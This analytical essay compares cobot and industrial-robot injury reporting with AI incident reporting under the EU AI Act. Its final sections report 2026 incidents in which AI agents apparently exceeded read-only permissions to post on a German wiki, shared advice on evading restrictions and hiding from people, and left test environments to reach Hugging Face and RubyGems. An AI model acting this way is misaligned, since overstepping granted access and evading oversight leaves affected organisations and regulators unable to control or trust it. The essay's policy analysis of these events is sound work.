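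The severe injury reports also leave out much of the country. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* explains that they come from only 32 of 54 states and territories, because the others run their own schemes. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) says the reports cover about half of American workers and totaled 9,034 in 2024. Sanders and colleagues found about ten robot accidents a year, so robots probably account for roughly one severe injury report in a thousand.

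### How many robots, and for how long

Carr concludes that traditional robots "have a good safety record". That may be right, but whether 41 deaths is a good record depends on how many robots there were and how long people worked near them. The Korean study shows that even a crude measure of exposure helps. Manufacturers had 96% of the accidents and 89% of the robots, so their accident rate per robot was about three times as high as in other sectors. Without the share of robots, a reader could attribute the whole difference to the number of robots in factories.

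A fair comparison between cobots and fenced robots would need a lot of data, because severe injuries are rare. If 150,000 stationary robots worked in the places that report to OSHA, the 54 accidents in eight years would amount to about one per 22,000 robot-years. Even with no severe injuries, a fleet of cobots would have to run for about 67,000 robot-years to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, which would take 10,000 cobots almost seven years.

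Even a result like that would not test the contact limits. The limits exist to prevent pain, bruises and other slight injuries, which employers don't have to report to OSHA as severe. If the limit for a clamped hand were twice as high as it should be, the reports might not change.

Compensation claims should pick up more of the smaller injuries, because a worker may claim for treatment without a hospital stay. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020 (2026)* uses these claims, again with a keyword search. It describes the growing use of robot arms that work alongside people and says that research on robot injuries is still limited. But much of the period it covers was before cobots were common, and counting claims without knowing the number of robots in use has the same weakness as the other counts. To find out whether the limits are right, someone would have to follow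 a group of cobot cells and record every painful contact along with the hours worked.

A low injury count may also have causes that have little to do with the standards. Gleirscher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most applications involved little physical collaboration, with people and robots sharing a space but taking turns in it. A robot that waits until the worker has left may never touch anyone, so its clean record can't be used to judge whether 140 newtons on a trapped hand is acceptable. Slow speeds probably help too. The standards would deserve some credit for that, since their contact limits are a large part of the reason cobots are slow, but the effect of slow speeds can't be separated from the effect of taking turns in the injury records.

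The counts do show how accidents happen. Sanders and colleagues conclude that factories need guards and detection systems that can recognise individual hands and fingers, and that measures for after a contact should concentrate on preventing amputations. In a cell like the one for tea boxes, a camera that recognises a standing adult could still miss the fingers under a descending box. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* already includes the finding about fingers in its scale for rating how badly a contact could hurt someone, and integrators can use that scale without knowing how many robots there were in 2015.

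### "Slow-motion robotics"

Sanneman, Fourie and Shah visited nine organisations in Germany, France and Italy for their 2020 study of industrial robots. One manufacturer of power tools and large appliances told them that "collaborative robotics is slow-motion robotics", though it added that attitudes were changing and that a robot could sometimes help a worker. Even two robot makers said that current uses were limited, but a carmaker saw many applications. Sanneman and colleagues warn that their sample was not random, so the interviews do not show how common these objections are.

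The other complaint is that the standards give too little guidance. Gleirscher and colleagues report that many manufacturers felt this way about ISO 10218 and the 2016 specification, and that a lack of good examples was holding back the use of cobots. Companies therefore went back to barriers or had people and robots work at different times. ISO has since published a much longer Part 2 of ISO 10218 and a test method with worked examples, which should help. But the length of Part 2 may put off small firms, and experts can still defend very different robot speeds for the same risk of trapping a hand.

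Public figures on the cost of this work are scarce, but a rough calculation shows that it is affordable for a cell that stays the same for years and becomes very expensive if the cell keeps changing. Suppose an arm costs €30,000 and a safety specialist charges €120 an hour. The 5.2 hours of force measurements that Kirschner and colleagues timed would cost about €620, or 2% of the arm's price. If the risk assessment, the changes to the gripper and the paperwork took another two weeks, they would add €9,600, almost a third of the price. Repeating the measurements for a new gripper every week would cost about €32,000 a year, more than the arm itself.

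Extra equipment can be costly too. One robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that touch-sensitive skins, which stop a robot's arm on contact, were starting to appear but that their price limited demand.

### Do strict limits send firms back to fences?

The contact limits probably do lead some firms to choose fences, because an arm that has to slow down for people produces less, and a fence is a familiar way to avoid that. However, we can't tell from the interviews how many firms chose a fence because of the limits and how many would have chosen one anyway because their job needed a fast or heavy robot. Nothing has gone wrong in the second case, since some work, such as handling sharp-edged sheet metal, should be done behind a barrier.

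The return to fences is more worrying if it exposes maintenance workers to machines that can kill them. More than half of the deaths in Layne's count happened during maintenance. A light arm with reliable limits on speed and force would be less dangerous to someone working within its reach, as long as those limits stayed on during the repair. Without injury rates for both kinds of robot, it is hard to say whether that outweighs the protection a fence gives everyone else.

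Some firms may instead leave the job to a person. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that adding 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduces injuries by 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. The figure covers industrial robots in general, and most of the benefit presumably comes from robots taking over dangerous or exhausting work, so it isn't evidence that standing next to a cobot is safe. But it does mean that an overcautious limit can hurt people. If the limit keeps a robot out of a packing hall, someone will keep lifting the boxes, and any back injury they suffer won't be counted as a robot accident.

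I would therefore not treat low injury numbers or slow sales as a verdict on the standards.

### Who hears about a workplace accident

When a worker is severely injured in an American factory, the employer reports it to OSHA, the hospital records the treatment, and the worker may claim compensation. Investigators sometimes visit the factory and publish advice. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes cases in which investigators suggested radio tags that warn when a worker is too close to the machine, or a second person to watch the operator. Investigators in Washington State also search injury data and inspectors' reports for other cases involving robots.

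One weakness of the severe injury reports is that employers write them, and Sanders and colleagues want the accounts to be more structured and detailed. The reports also rarely include near misses. If a robot arm swings at full speed through the place where a worker stood a moment earlier, nobody goes to hospital and OSHA never hears of it. Still, an employer would find it hard to hide an amputation, because the injured worker has good reason to tell someone.

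### The duty to report AI incidents

China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)*. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to file one. The Code of Practice adds deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

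The duty came under scrutiny in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that the agent ran on its models (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained, "We learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*).

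A European Commission official gave a different account. According to the official, OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July. Both accounts can be true if Benifei was speaking for Parliament or the public, since a company can brief the Commission privately. In that case, his complaint about secrecy is fair, but it doesn't show that OpenAI failed to inform the Commission.

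Later cases give better grounds for complaint. In May and June, OpenAI agents with permission only to read a dormant German programming wiki found a way to write to it. Benton (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the agents made more than 18,000 posts, some about getting around restrictions and hiding from people. Outside researchers discovered the posts. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had a formal report but would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether there was undue delay.

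In another incident, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

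### Incidents that start no clock

The wiki incident shows why that lack of clarity matters. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so the fifteen-day deadline for serious harm may not have applied. But a regulator should want to hear early about agents that take over a website and exchange advice on avoiding detection. Such an AI near miss is also easier to document than one in a factory, because the developer usually has a log of what the agents did.

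The doubt about whether the Act covers models still in testing also affects reporting. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty. In a factory, an employer whose robot crushes someone's hand during a trial run can't avoid reporting the injury by arguing that the robot wasn't on sale yet.

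The harder problem is that the developer may be the only one who can find out what happened. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but at least some of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned of it only when they were told, months after the earliest activity. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. Benifei wants the AI Office to use its access to models and run its own evaluations instead of relying on companies to report themselves. He is right that self-reporting is weaker here than in a factory, where the injured worker is a witness. But evaluating a model won't reveal what its agents did last month. To find that out, the Office or someone independent would need to inspect the logs.

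This work needs more staff, and the Commission has asked for 38 more posts for the Office in the 2027 budget, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

Public lists of AI incidents don't fill the gap, because they depend largely on the press. One entry in the OECD's monitor, *EU Demands Early Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Fears* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of a news story in which officials wanted to examine a model and nobody had been hurt. Such a list helps track what worries people, but the number of entries would be an even poorer measure of the danger of AI than the number of accidents is of the danger of robots.

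The Commission may soon test the reporting duty in formal proceedings. According to the Russian news site Vesti, Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip to January. Either date would be about half a year after the first disclosures. One large manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that a new generation of robot arms takes about seven years, so robot regulators have time to learn at that pace. AI companies often replace a model within months, so the models that broke out may no longer be in use by the time the Commission reaches a decision.
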